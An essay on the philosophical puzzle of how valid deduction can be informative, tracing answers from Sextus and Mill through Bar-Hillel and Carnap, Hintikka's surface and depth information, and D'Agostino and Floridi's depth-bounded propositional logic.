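# The scandal of deduction: how valid inference can be informative

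## What is the puzzle, and what were the first answers to it?

The scandal of deduction is a problem in the philosophy of logic about how valid inference can be informative. An inference is valid if its conclusion is true in every possible case in which all its premises are true. The usual explanation for this guarantee is that the premises already contain the conclusion. From "this figure is a right-angled triangle" it follows that the figure is a triangle, and nobody learns much from that. But Pythagoras' theorem follows from Euclid's axioms in the same sense, and people who understood the axioms have still had to learn the theorem. If the premises already contain the conclusion, it is hard to see how mathematicians learn anything by proving theorems.

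Duncombe, in *The Scandal of Deduction and Aristotle’s Method for Discovering Syllogisms* (2020), sets the puzzle out as a short argument. In slightly different words:

1. A valid inference has no novel conclusion.
2. An inference without a novel conclusion is useless.
3. So valid inferences are useless.

Hardly anyone accepts the last line, and since the argument is itself valid, one of the premises has to go. (A reader who finds the last line surprising already has a little evidence against it.)

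The philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel gave one of the earlier modern versions of the puzzle in their 1934 textbook *An Introduction to Logic and Scientific Method*. They argued that an inference is invalid if its premises do not contain the conclusion, and useless if the conclusion does not differ from the premises. No conclusion can be both contained in the premises and new, so "inferences cannot be both valid and useful". Larese (2019), in *The Principle of Analyticity of Logic*, treats this as a case of an older puzzle, the paradox of analysis. Explaining that a brother is a male sibling is trivial if the two terms mean the same thing, and wrong if they do not.

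### Circular proof: Sextus and Mill

People have criticized deduction since antiquity, though the ancient criticism was different. The sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who probably lived in the second or third century CE (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Sextus Empiricus*, 2014), attacked the syllogisms of Aristotle's school, the Peripatetics, in his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* (II.195–197). A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises that share a term. One of his examples is "Every human is animate; Socrates is human; therefore Socrates is animate."

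Sextus asked where the universal premise comes from. The Peripatetics answered that it comes from induction. Dio is human and animate, so are Plato and Socrates, and so on for all humans. A single exception would refute the generalisation. Sextus's stock example of an exception was the crocodile, which the ancients wrongly believed to be the only animal that opens its mouth by moving its upper jaw. The induction must therefore include Socrates to support "every human is animate", and the syllogism is circular because it then uses that premise to prove that Socrates is animate.

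Bobzien (2026), in *Sextus Empiricus on Peripatetic Syllogistic*, judges this argument fallacious because induction does not reach its conclusions by necessity. Someone who generalises from Dio and Plato to all humans may never have examined Socrates, so the universal premise need not depend on the conclusion about him. The sceptic still has a point, though, because a universal premise that rests on only some of its instances is open to doubt, and so is the conclusion about Socrates drawn from it.

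John Stuart Mill took up the charge again in *A System of Logic* (1843, Book II, chapter 3) and accepted it in full. He wrote that every syllogism, considered as a proof, begs the question, because nobody can be sure that all men are mortal while still in doubt about any individual man. Yet he also thought it obvious that people learn new truths by general reasoning. His example was the Duke of Wellington, who was alive when Mill wrote. Nobody had observed the Duke's death, but everybody knew he would die, and anyone asked for a reason would have replied that all men do.

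Archbishop Richard Whately, the leading English defender of the syllogism, had already answered that the premises assert the conclusion only by implication, and that reasoning unfolds it. Mill objected that asserting something by implication can only mean asserting it without realizing one is doing so, which raises the question of whether the speaker had any right to make the general statement in the first place. Whately's answer also did not explain how the whole of geometry could be "wrapt up" in a few definitions and axioms.

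Mill's own solution was that the real inference runs from particular cases to other particular cases. Our evidence that Wellington will die is that John, Thomas and everyone else whose life has run its course have died. We can infer directly from their deaths to his, just as a burnt child expects the next flame to burn without forming a general rule about fire. "All men are mortal" records the inferences that the evidence licenses. Someone who later applies it to Wellington is consulting that record, and crediting the record with the discovery is like "referring a person to his own notes for the origin of his knowledge". Mill still thought the notes useful, because stating a generalization can bring counterexamples to mind. A Roman living under Marcus Aurelius, after a series of good emperors, might have expected Commodus to be a just ruler. Writing out the general claim that all Roman emperors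 are just would have reminded him of Nero and Domitian.

This works well for mortality, but much less well for universal premises that people know without having surveyed any instances. One example is the theorem that every whole number greater than 1 is either prime or a product of primes. Someone who knows it can conclude that a particular fifty-digit number is prime or a product of primes without trying to factorise it, even if nobody has ever looked at that number before. The inference is not circular, because the evidence for the theorem did not include that number. But Mill's repair does not fit either, because the evidence for the theorem is a proof, and factorising individual numbers, however many, could not replace it.

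Mill anticipated cases of this kind. He said that a demonstration in geometry strictly proves something about one circle, the one in the diagram, and that we then see we could repeat the process for any other. That may be right, but the demonstration about the one circle still consists of deductive steps, which are what needed explaining. He also considered general premises that come from authority, such as a statute, where the general rule really is the starting point. He said that applying such a rule is interpretation, not inference. But working out one's liability under a long tax code can bring surprises, and calling the process interpretation does not explain them.

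### No information: the modern charge

Sextus and Mill asked whether anyone can have grounds for the premises without already having grounds for the conclusion. Someone can, if the premises rest on a theorem, a statute or the word of a trusted witness. The modern objection applies even if we take the premises as given. It is that the conclusion contains nothing that isn't already in the premises, so a person who has them gains nothing by drawing it.

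Making this exact requires a measure of how much content a sentence has. Karl Popper suggested in 1934 that a sentence has more content the more it rules out. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap developed this idea into a theory in the early 1950s. A possible world, in this theory, is one complete way things could be, as far as the language can describe it. The semantic information of a sentence is its content, measured by the possible worlds it rules out. A tautology, which is a sentence true in every possible case because of its logical form alone, rules out none.

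D’Agostino and Floridi (2008), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, give the two standard measures. Write Pr(P) for the probability of the sentence P before any evidence comes in. Then the content of P is

CONT(P) = 1 − Pr(P)

and its informativeness, in bits, is

INF(P) = −log₂ Pr(P).

Both measures go up as the sentence gets less likely. The second is useful because it adds up across independent sentences. If p and q are independent and each has probability 1/2, each carries 1 bit and the two together carry 2. Their contents are 1/2 each, but the content of the pair is only 3/4.

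A language with just two simple sentences, p and q, has four possible worlds: both true, only p true, only q true, and neither true. In this example, the worlds are equally likely, and we infer q from "p or q" and "not p".

| Sentence | Worlds ruled out | Pr | CONT | INF (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p or q | neither true | 3/4 | 1/4 | about 0.415 |
| not p | both true; only p true | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
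| the two premises together | all except "only q true" | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2 |
| q | only p true; neither true | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| p or not p | none | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The premises together carry 2 bits. This is more than the sum of their separate figures, because "not p" leaves two worlds and "p or q" then halves that number, which adds a full bit. The conclusion q carries 1 bit on its own. But the premises leave only one world, and q is true in it. The probability of q given the premises is therefore 1, so q adds −log₂ 1 = 0 bits to them.

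The same is true of any valid inference. The conclusion is true in every world where the premises are all true, so the premises together already rule out every world that the conclusion rules out. The conclusion therefore adds no information, even if some worlds are more probable than others, as long as the premises have some chance of being true. The length of the proof makes no difference either. A thousand-page proof adds as little as a one-line proof, and every theorem of pure logic, however hard to find, gets the same score as "p or not p". A contradiction gets the highest score because it rules out every world. Bar-Hillel and Carnap accepted this odd result, remarking of a self-contradictory sentence that "it is too informative to be true".

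Anyone who accepts the measure can therefore prove mathematically that valid inferences have no novel conclusions, a premise that was previously supported only by a metaphor about containment. D'Agostino (2014), in *Analytic Inference and the Informational Meaning of the Logical Operators*, separates two things philosophers may mean when they call an inference "analytic". One is that the truth of the premises guarantees the truth of the conclusion by the meaning of the logical words alone. The other is that anyone who possesses the information that the premises are true thereby possesses the information that the conclusion is true. The table establishes the guarantee, but it is much less clear whether it also establishes anything about what information people possess, and most of the later debate is about that.

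The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka named the puzzle. C. D. Broad had called the unsolved problems of induction a scandal of philosophy, and Hintikka added that there was "an equally disquieting scandal of deduction". He thought any clever freshman could expose it by asking what the point of logic and mathematics would be if deduction gave no new information in any sense. Writers usually cite the phrase from his 1973 book *Logic, Language-Games and Information*, but Duncombe traces it to a 1970 paper. The British philosopher Michael Dummett put the absurd consequence more bluntly. If deduction gave no new information, a person who had accepted the axioms of a theory would thereby know all its theorems, and mathematics "would be merely a matter of getting things down on paper".

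### Early ways out

The logical empiricists, a circle of philosophers and scientists in the 1920s and 1930s, held that all knowledge of the world comes from experience. Mathematics threatened this view because it seemed to be knowledge of the world gained by thought alone. They therefore had a reason to want deduction to be empty. If theorems were tautologies, with no information about the world, mathematics was no longer a counterexample. But they then had to explain why anybody bothers to prove theorems, and several of them gave much the same explanation.

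Hans Hahn wrote in 1933 that when we assert some propositions we implicitly assert others, without immediately seeing everything we have asserted, and that deduction makes us conscious of it. "An omniscient being has no need for logic and mathematics," he said. A. J. Ayer agreed in 1936 that an infinitely powerful intellect would take no interest in either, though he thought deduction also shows us something about our own use of symbols. In the most quoted statement of the view, Carl Hempel wrote in 1945 that Pythagoras' theorem contains nothing "objectively or theoretically new" compared with the postulates of geometry, but that its content may be psychologically new because we had not noticed it in them. Later writers would say that human beings are not logically omniscient, meaning that they do not know every logical consequence of what they know. Ludwig Wittgenstein went further and blamed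 notation, holding that in a suitable one we could see what follows from what just by inspection.

Hintikka objected that if the novelty of a theorem is psychological, as Hempel held, proof becomes "some sort of intellectual psycho-analysis" that helps us to see without inhibition what was in front of us all along. Hempel could have dismissed this as a complaint about dignity. A stronger objection is that, although a theorem may be new to one student and familiar to another, the difficulty of theorems does not vary from person to person in the way inhibitions do. For some 350 years, everyone who tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem failed. If the only obstacle had been inattention or some quirk of the individual mind, we would expect a few people to have been free of it. Larese also concludes that the obstacle looks like an objective barrier rather than a personal failing, and connects it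 with results about computation. Hintikka's own remedy was to distinguish "depth" information, which deduction cannot increase, from "surface" information, which it can.

Gottlob Frege had given a quite different answer half a century before Hempel, in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884). He tried to show that arithmetic reduces to logic. Arithmetic plainly yields new knowledge, so if the reduction succeeded, logic would have to yield it too, and Frege looked forward to the end of what he called "the legend of the sterility of pure logic". He wrote that definitions contain the conclusions we draw from them in the way a seed contains a plant, and not in the way a house contains its beams.

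The image rested on a view about how people form concepts. George Boole's logic, as Frege saw it, makes new concepts only by combining old ones, as when "human" is the overlap of "animal" and "rational". If concepts are areas on a map, this method marks out new areas using only boundary lines that were already there. Frege's own method starts from a whole statement and treats parts of it as replaceable. In 2⁴ = 16, letting the 2 vary gives the concept of a fourth root of 16, letting the 4 vary gives the concept of a logarithm of 16 to the base 2, and letting both the 2 and the 16 vary gives the relation of a number to its fourth power. These concepts are not explicit in the equation, so someone has to find them in it.

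Dummett built an account of fruitful deduction on this. One thing is intermediate in size between two others when it is smaller than one of them and larger than the other. Suppose Neptune is either smaller than Jupiter and larger than Mars, or smaller than Mars and larger than Jupiter. Then some body is intermediate in size between Jupiter and Mars. To see this, one has to pick out the three-place pattern in a premise that doesn't use the word "intermediate". That takes some creativity, so a person can attend to the premise and still not know the conclusion. The inference is still valid, because the pattern is there for anyone to find.

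Frege's account improves on Hempel's because it locates what the reasoner has to work on in the structure of the sentences rather than in facts about a particular reasoner. But his image of the seed gives no way to say that one proof yields more than another, or to identify the inferences that yield nothing. The four-world table still gives 0 for Dummett's example. A defender of Hempel could also reply that noticing a pattern happens in a mind, so the novelty is psychological after all. Frege himself seems to have moved toward that view. Larese traces how Frege changed his mind after he distinguished the sense of an expression from the thing it refers to. By 1914 he was calling definitions "wholly inessential and dispensable" from a logical point of view, and allowing them importance only for how human beings actually think.

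Hempel, Frege and Hintikka disagree about what kind of novelty a conclusion can have, but they all look for some. Duncombe thinks the problem starts with this search for novelty. On his reading, Aristotle would have accepted that a conclusion may offer nothing new, but denied that this makes the inference useless. His evidence is a procedure in the *Prior Analytics* (I.27–31) for finding syllogisms, which works backwards from a conclusion the reasoner already has.

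The reasoner first lists, for each term of interest, what is true of everything the term covers, what the term itself is true of, and what cannot belong to it. Suppose the reasoner wants to prove that every biologist is a scholar. The list of terms that "scholar" is true of includes "geneticist", "physicist" and "scientist". The list of terms true of every biologist includes "rational", "human" and "scientist". "Scientist" is on both lists, so it supplies the premises for a conclusion the reasoner already had in mind: every scientist is a scholar, and every biologist is a scientist.

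Aristotle nevertheless had several uses for the result. It can make a person certain of something they only believed. It can show how a known fact connects to the rest of a science, which is what he meant by understanding it, and a teacher can use it to show a pupil why a theorem they had taken on trust holds. It can also win one of the formal debates that Aristotle describes in the *Topics*. In these, the answerer picks a thesis, say that knowledge and perception are the same, and the questioner tries to extract its denial. Both players know from the start what conclusion the questioner wants. The questioner needs premises the answerer will grant, and the lists supply them. For example, if nothing remembered is perceived and everything remembered is known, then something known is not perceived.

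Duncombe does not claim that Aristotle solved the puzzle, which nobody had posed in his day. He argues that a deduction can be useful even when its conclusion is not new, and this seems right. But as he allows, a lack of novelty is still worrying where people look to deduction for new knowledge, most obviously in mathematics. Even in his own cases, the reasoner seems to discover something new, namely that premises already on a list are enough to establish the conclusion. Written out, that discovery is the sentence "if every scientist is a scholar and every biologist is a scientist, then every biologist is a scholar", which is a tautology and so worth 0 bits on Bar-Hillel and Carnap's measure. The questioner in the debate did not have the corresponding sentence about memory before searching the lists, and wins by finding it.

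## Can deduction increase information objectively? Hintikka's answer

Hintikka looked for a kind of novelty that depends on the inference and not on who makes it. He started from Immanuel Kant's account of geometry. Kant called a judgment analytic if the concept of its subject already contains the concept of its predicate, and synthetic if it does not. He held that mathematical judgments are synthetic, and one of his examples was the theorem that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. Nobody can get this theorem just by thinking about the concept of a triangle. A geometer draws a triangle, extends one side past a corner, and draws a line through that corner parallel to the opposite side. Three angles now meet at the corner along a straight line, so they add up to two right angles, and each equals a different angle of the triangle. The proof needs two lines that do not appear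 in the statement of the theorem.

Hintikka thought the extra lines mattered most. He called a step in an argument synthetic if it introduces a new individual, and analytic if it deals only with individuals already introduced. An individual is any single object, such as a line, a number or a person. In modern logic, the closest equivalent to drawing a line is a rule called existential instantiation. It lets a reasoner who knows that something has a certain property give that thing a name, say a, and then reason about a.

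This reading of Kant is open to doubt. Larese points out that Kant never applied his distinction to logic, and that his best-known synthetic judgment, 7 + 5 = 12, is analytic by Hintikka's definition. But the definition does not depend on Kant, and it allowed Hintikka to say of logic what Kant had said of mathematics. The logic Kant knew could handle very little reasoning about relations, so he counted as mathematics much of the reasoning we now treat as logic.

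### Counting individuals

First-order logic is the modern logic of "every" and "some", applied to properties and relations. Its quantifiers are ∀x ("every individual x is such that") and ∃x ("there is at least one individual x such that"). The depth of a sentence is the largest number of quantifiers nested one inside another. "Everybody admires somebody", or ∀x∃y Axy, has depth 2. Hintikka took each quantifier in a nest to introduce one more individual, so depth counts the individuals we have to consider in relation to one another. He defined a sentence's degree as its depth plus the number of names in it. "All men admire Buddha" has depth 1 and degree 2. On this version of the definition, a proof is synthetic if some step has a higher degree than the premises and the conclusion.

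Larese illustrates this with an inference about points and coloured arrows, simplified from one by the logician George Boolos. It has three premises:

1. If a red arrow runs from one point to another, there is a point in between, with a green arrow from the first point to it and a green arrow from it to the second.
2. If a green arrow runs from one point to another, there is a point in between, with blue arrows in the same arrangement.
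3. Ink spreads along blue arrows. If a blue arrow runs from an inked point to another point, the second point has ink on it too.

The conclusion is that ink spreads along red arrows. The first two premises have depth 3, and the third premise and the conclusion have depth 2. To prove the conclusion, take a red arrow from a to b and suppose a has ink on it. The first premise gives a point c between a and b. The second gives a point d between a and c, and a point e between c and b. The ink then spreads from a to d, then to c, e and finally b. The proof needs five points, although no premise involves more than three.

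However, another proof of the same conclusion never needs more than three points at once. We first prove from the second and third premises that ink spreads along green arrows, then use that result and the first premise to show that it spreads along red ones. So the five points belong to one proof, and we can't yet say that the inference itself requires them. Larese (2023), in *Hintikka's conception of syntheticity as the introduction of new individuals*, makes the general point that Hintikka's count can miss new individuals that never appear together in a single step. We need the more technical part of Hintikka's theory to find inferences that require greater depth however we prove them.

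### Constituents

Carnap had described possible worlds by saying which properties and relations every individual has. This requires a name for every individual, and Hintikka objected that finding out which individuals there are, and how many, is part of the work of science. He therefore used constituents, which describe kinds of worlds instead. A constituent describes a kind of world as fully as a fixed number of nested quantifiers allows.

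The simplest case is a language with one property, "red", and depth 1. There are two kinds of individual, red and not red, and a constituent specifies which kinds exist. If we ignore the empty world, there are three constituents: everything is red, nothing is red, and some things are red while others are not. "Something is red" is true in the first and the third, so it is equivalent to the disjunction "either everything is red, or some things are and others are not". Hintikka proved that every first-order sentence is equivalent to a disjunction of the constituents it allows. He called this disjunction the sentence's distributive normal form.

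Relations make the descriptions much larger. Suppose the only relation is "admires" and the depth is 2. To describe a person, we first say whether they admire themselves. We then consider how anybody at all might be related to them. This second person may or may not admire the first person, may or may not be admired by the first person, and may or may not admire themselves, which makes eight possibilities. For each, we say whether there is such a person. That gives 2 × 2⁸ = 512 kinds of people. A constituent specifies which of these kinds exist, so there are 2⁵¹² constituents, a number with 155 digits. Larese quotes the same figure from the logician Timm Lampert, who also gives the number for depth 3, which is 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ, where n = 1 + 2³⁵.

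Each constituent splits into deeper ones when we allow another quantifier. "Some people admire themselves and others do not" is a constituent of depth 1. At depth 2 it becomes a long disjunction of fuller descriptions, which specify who else these people admire and who admires them.

Many of the descriptions are impossible. One of the 512 kinds is a person who admires themselves and admires nobody. A constituent might also include both a person who admires everybody and a person whom nobody admires. Hintikka called inconsistencies like these trivial, because we can find them by mechanically checking the constituent as it stands. Other constituents pass every such check but are still inconsistent. We discover this only by splitting them into deeper constituents until, at some depth, all the resulting descriptions are trivially inconsistent.

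Hidden inconsistency is unavoidable because first-order logic is undecidable. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every first-order sentence, whether it is valid. For a fixed vocabulary there are only finitely many constituents at each depth, and a sentence is valid if its normal form includes all the consistent ones. So an algorithm that picked out every inconsistent constituent would also decide validity, which is impossible. Splitting an inconsistent constituent will eventually expose the inconsistency, but there is no general method for working out how deep to go, so a constituent that has survived a thousand rounds may still be inconsistent.

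This also answers the doubt about the arrows. Some inferences need more depth than their premises and conclusion have, no matter how we prove them. If we could always choose intermediate results that kept a proof within that depth, first-order logic would be decidable, which it is not. Up to rewording, there are only finitely many sentences of that depth in a given vocabulary, so we could search through all the proofs that use them.

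Hintikka's method of proof shows how much a deduction increases information. To prove G from F, we rewrite both as disjunctions of constituents at the same depth. We then delete the trivially inconsistent constituents, split the rest into constituents one level deeper, and repeat. If G follows from F, then at some depth every constituent that survives in F is also in G. The inference is synthetic of degree e if this takes e extra levels of depth, and analytic if it takes none.

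### Depth information and surface information

We can now give the constituents probabilities. The probability of a sentence is the sum of the probabilities of the constituents in its normal form, and its information is −log₂ of that sum, as in Bar-Hillel and Carnap's theory. Trivially inconsistent constituents get probability 0. It is less obvious whether constituents with hidden inconsistencies should also get 0, and Hintikka defined two measures, one for each answer.

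Depth information gives positive probability only to the constituents that are consistent. It is close to Bar-Hillel and Carnap's measure. Deduction cannot increase it, so the logical empiricists were right about depth information. But nobody can calculate it in general, because no algorithm finds all the inconsistent constituents. Hintikka thought such measures were "well-nigh absurd", since one purpose of measuring information is to let us review what we know.

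Surface information gives positive probability to every constituent that is not trivially inconsistent at a given depth. It is computable in principle, and deduction can increase it, because a proof may eliminate merely apparent possibilities. As the depth increases, the surface information of a sentence converges on its depth information.

Hintikka could therefore reject the premise that valid inferences never have novel conclusions without appealing to psychology. Whether a constituent is trivially inconsistent at a given depth depends on its form, so it does not vary between readers. He also argued that surface information is about the world as well as our concepts, because someone who eliminates a constituent learns that no individuals are related in a certain way. Merely apparent possibilities can also affect what people do. For example, a planner who has not yet seen that a timetable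 is impossible may keep a room free for it.

### Does the number always go up?

A toy calculation shows that surface information can rise or fall when a constituent turns out to be inconsistent. Suppose there are eight constituents, each with probability 1/8, and a sentence F allows three of them. F then has probability 3/8 and carries log₂(8/3), or 1.42 bits. Now suppose one of F's three turns out to be inconsistent, and we spread its probability evenly over the other seven. F allows two of the seven, so it carries log₂(7/2), or 1.81 bits. Deduction has apparently added 0.39 bits. But if F had already ruled out the inconsistent constituent, F allows three of the remaining seven, and its information falls to log₂(7/3), or 1.22 bits.

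Hintikka's rule, as Larese reports it, spreads the probability unevenly. We trace the eliminated constituent back through the shallower constituents it came from, stop at the first that still has a surviving descendant, and share the probability among that constituent's surviving descendants. Suppose the eight constituents in the example came in pairs from four shallower ones: 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, 7 and 8. If one member of a pair is eliminated, the other gets its probability. Let F allow 1, 2 and 3.

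| Constituent removed | Bits in F, even spread | Bits in F, Hintikka's rule |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 1 (F allows both members of the pair) | 1.81 | 1.42 |
| 3 (F allows it but not its partner) | 1.81 | 2 |
| 4 (F allows only its partner) | 1.22 | 1 |
| 5 (F allows neither member) | 1.22 | 1.42 |

Hintikka's rule is more sensible in one way, since removing constituent 5 no longer affects a sentence that had excluded the whole pair. But surface information can still fall, and it can stay the same even when one of F's own possibilities disappears. The fall in the fourth case makes some sense, because F's earlier value counted the exclusion of constituent 4, which was never possible. Still, not every successful deduction raises the surface information of its premises.

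A safer version of the claim concerns the conditional "if F, then G", where G follows from F. Suppose G allows constituents 2 and 3 but not 1, and nobody has discovered that 1 is inconsistent. The conditional then rules out constituent 1, so it has probability 7/8 and carries about 0.19 bits of surface information. Once someone exposes the inconsistency, the conditional carries none. Its surface information can't be negative, and the result fits Hintikka's remark that valid inferences are all tautologies in depth but "not all surface tautologies".

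Hintikka later lost confidence in the weights. In *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics* (2005), he wrote that there seems to be no interesting way to weight merely apparent possibilities, and proposed measuring surface information by how difficult they are to eliminate. That avoids the awkward numbers in the table. But it measures how much work a deduction takes, which can be a lot even when nobody cared about the possibility it eliminates.

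### Objections

Sagüillo (2014), in *Hintikka on Information and Deduction*, thinks that there is only one kind of information and that Hintikka, by using two measures, mistakes a difference in access to it for a difference in kind. On his view, the premises contain the conclusion's information whether or not anybody has noticed, and a deduction gives us knowledge that they do. As he puts it, "propositions imply and people infer". Hintikka could reply that he wanted to measure exactly what people have access to, and that his constituents give it a structure that is the same for everyone. Sagüillo agrees with him that the novelty of a conclusion is not merely psychological, so they disagree partly about the word "information".

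The measure also depends on how we write things down. Larese repeats a complaint by the logicians Veikko Rantala and Vitaly Tselishchev that we could make an inference look more informative by adding irrelevant steps. Hintikka would accept some of this dependence, because he meant surface information to differ between equivalent sentences whose equivalence is hard to see. It is harder to accept that irrelevant steps should make an inference more informative.

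Larese finds more basic faults in the way Hintikka counts individuals. "Everything is F and everything is G" has degree 1 when written as ∀xFx ∧ ∀yGy and degree 2 when written as ∀x∀y(Fx ∧ Gy), although the two formulas are plainly equivalent. "Somebody is rich and somebody is happy" also has degree 1, but to understand it we have to allow for two people, since the rich person may not be the happy one.

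Hintikka's preferred definition has a further problem: it counts the individuals in the conclusion as if they were already given. Suppose everybody admires somebody. Then everybody admires somebody who admires somebody. To prove this, take any person, Ann. She admires someone, say Ben, and Ben admires someone, say Cleo. Hintikka's definition makes this argument analytic because the conclusion has depth 3, even though the argument looks synthetic, since the premise has depth 2 and the proof needs a third person. He wanted an argument to get the same verdict as its contrapositive, which goes from the denial of the conclusion to the denial of the premise. Larese sees no reason why it should, and I think her example supports her. Someone who starts from the denial of the conclusion already has three individuals to work with, while someone who starts from the premise has to find the third.

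She nevertheless defends the original idea that synthetic arguments bring in new individuals. Her repair belongs to the "depth-bounded" logics that D'Agostino and Larese (2023) offer as an alternative to Hintikka's system. She rewrites the premises with all their quantifiers in front, using as few quantifiers as possible. If a proof needs more names than there are quantifiers, it has introduced a new individual. The argument about Ann, Ben and Cleo has two quantifiers and three names, so it is synthetic. If we add the premise that people always admire their admirers, it follows that everybody admires somebody who admires them back. That proof needs only Ann and Ben, so it is analytic. This test is much easier to use than Hintikka's normal forms, although finding the version of the premises with the fewest quantifiers can take some deduction.

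The most damaging objection is that Hintikka's measure gives no increase in information for many valid inferences. The philosopher Sebastian Sequoiah-Grayson argued in 2008, as Larese does too, that it gives none in propositional logic, which deals only with words like "and", "or" and "not", or in the logic of one-place predicates such as "red". These logics have no hidden inconsistencies, because the kinds of individual can exist in any combination. Whether there are red things, for example, has no bearing on whether there are things that aren't red. Surface information and depth information are therefore equal, and every valid inference scores zero. Duncombe notes that this includes Aristotle's syllogisms. The measure also gives no increase for the many inferences about relations that need no extra depth. Hintikka had mocked the logical empiricists for reducing proof to a kind of therapy,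 and Larese asks whether he has to say the same about all these inferences.

Hintikka could answer that these logics are decidable. Anyone can use a mechanical procedure to find out what follows from their premises, so in a reasonable sense they already have that information. But D'Agostino (2017) quotes his demand that a realistic measure should reflect the information "which we actually possess", rather than what is only potentially available. If nobody has time to carry out the procedure, we do not seem to actually possess the information it would give us. Hintikka's own theory has the same problem even where it does find new information. It assumes that removing trivially inconsistent constituents takes no work, but with one relation and a depth of only 2 there are already 2⁵¹² constituents to check.

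## Can even propositional logic be informative? D'Agostino and Floridi's answer

Hintikka was content to call propositional logic uninformative. The classic case for this view is Wittgenstein's claim in the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921) that a suitable notation would let us see by inspection what follows from what. If Wittgenstein was right, a deduction seems to teach us something only because our usual notation doesn't show this.

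Truth tables are the obvious model for such a notation. A truth table has one row for each way of making the atomic sentences (those with no logical words) true or false. To test an inference, we check that the conclusion is true in every row where all the premises are true. For "P or Q, not P, so Q", the four rows are Bar-Hillel and Carnap's four possible worlds, and anyone can see that the conclusion is true in the one row where both premises are true.

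A truth table for n atomic sentences has 2ⁿ rows, so it quickly becomes too large to check. Ten atomic sentences need 1,024 rows, but a hundred need about 1.27 × 10³⁰, which would take a computer checking a billion rows a second some 40 trillion years. Many inferences can be checked by much faster methods, and D'Agostino (2013) notes in *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* that some are very efficient on average. But nobody has found a method that is fast in every case.

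A theorem that Stephen Cook proved in 1971 suggests that nobody will find a fast test for tautologies. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if an algorithm solves it in a time bounded by a polynomial in the size of the input, such as n² or n³. P is the class of tractable yes-or-no problems. NP is the class of problems for which we can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one is hard, as with filling in a very large sudoku grid. Cook's theorem implies that a polynomial-time test for tautologies would give us a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but the question is still open.

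The case against Wittgenstein therefore rests on a conjecture, as D'Agostino and Floridi acknowledge. They add that if a second conjecture, almost as widely accepted, is true, the length of proofs in propositional logic has no practical bound either. We might then be unable even to write down a proof that a conclusion follows. So they extend Hintikka's complaint about measures of information that nobody can calculate to measures that nobody can *feasibly* calculate.

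D'Agostino illustrates this with a bet. The clues and rules of a hard sudoku determine the digit in a certain cell by propositional logic alone, so on Bar-Hillel and Carnap's account a player who has read the clues already has that information. Someone offers her one euro if she names the digit correctly, but she must pay a million if she gets it wrong. If she really had the information, refusing the bet would mean giving up a free euro. Yet refusing is sensible unless she has time to solve the puzzle.

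### Holding information

D'Agostino and Floridi think the problem comes from the usual definitions of the logical words. A truth table specifies when "P or Q" is true, whether or not anybody can find out. They propose instead to read "true" as "we hold the information that it is true" and "false" as "we hold the information that it is false", though often we hold neither piece of information.

On this reading the truth tables are no longer correct. In D'Agostino's example, we know that a roulette ball will land on red or black (ignoring the green zero), but we don't know which. We also know that "it will land on red and on black" is false, without knowing which half is false. Nor does the information we have about the parts of a sentence determine the information we have about the whole. We have no information about whether the number will be red or whether it will be even, and we have none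 about "red or even" either, although we do know that "red or black" is true.

They therefore define the logical words by rules that use only information we already hold. Some rules take sentences apart, as when we infer Q from the information that "P or Q" is true and P is false. If we hold that "if P then Q" is true, we may infer Q from P, or infer that P is false if we hold that Q is false. If we hold that "P and Q" is false and P is true, we may infer that Q is false. Other rules build sentences up, as when we infer "P or Q" from P. An inference has depth 0 if we can justify it by these rules alone.

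"P or Q, not P, so Q" has depth 0. Anyone who accepted both premises but denied Q would show that they had not understood "or". The inference is like an easy step in a sudoku, where the digits already in place leave only one candidate for a cell.

Suppose instead that a parcel is coming by train or by van. If it is coming by train, it will arrive today, and if it is coming by van, it will arrive today. So it will arrive today. The form is "P or Q, if P then R, if Q then R, so R". We can't infer P or infer Q from the first premise without knowing that the other is false, and we can't use the conditionals without knowing that P is true, that Q is true, or that R is false. We could build longer sentences out of the premises, but D'Agostino and Floridi prove that this never helps unless the premises already contradict each other at depth 0.

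So we have to suppose something. Suppose P is true. Then R follows from the second premise. Now suppose P is false. Then Q follows from the first premise, and R follows from Q and the third premise. R follows either way, so it doesn't depend on either supposition.

D'Agostino and Floridi call P and its denial virtual information, after the virtual particles of physics, which appear in pairs and quickly vanish. The premises contain neither supposition, but the proof has to use both. They compare this to Euclid's proof that certain triangles are congruent, which many interpreters think involved moving one triangle on top of the other. If the triangles are mirror images, we have to lift one out of the plane and turn it over. The inhabitants of Edwin Abbott's two-dimensional Flatland could follow that proof only by imagining a space outside their own. D'Agostino and Floridi call an argument synthetic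 when it brings in a new assumption, rather than a new individual as in Hintikka's account, so even propositional logic has synthetic arguments.

### Counting the layers

Each nested layer of suppositions adds one to the depth. We can derive a conclusion at depth k if, for some atomic sentence, we reach the conclusion at depth k − 1 both when we suppose the sentence true and when we suppose it false. Suppositions made one after another add no depth if we drop each one before making the next. D'Agostino, Gabbay and colleagues (2024) describe this system at book length in *Depth-bounded Reasoning. Volume 1*. Solares-Rojas (2025), in the review *M. D'Agostino, S. Modgil and C. Larese. Depth-Bounded Reasoning. Volume I*, says the book opens with the difference between solving a sudoku in ink and needing a pencil and eraser. Depth 0 corresponds to the part we can do in ink, because it requires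 no suppositions.

No tautology has depth 0, because the rules need some information to start from. "P or not P" has depth 1. If we suppose that P is true, we can build "P or not P" from P, and if we suppose that P is false, we can build it from "not P".

As the depth increases, the hierarchy converges to the whole of classical propositional logic. If an inference has n atomic sentences, n nested suppositions give each of them a truth value. Each combination of suppositions is then a row of the truth table, and the depth-0 rules are enough to work out the rest of the row. Reasoning at depth n can therefore mean checking all 2ⁿ rows, but many inferences need far fewer nested suppositions than they have atomic sentences.

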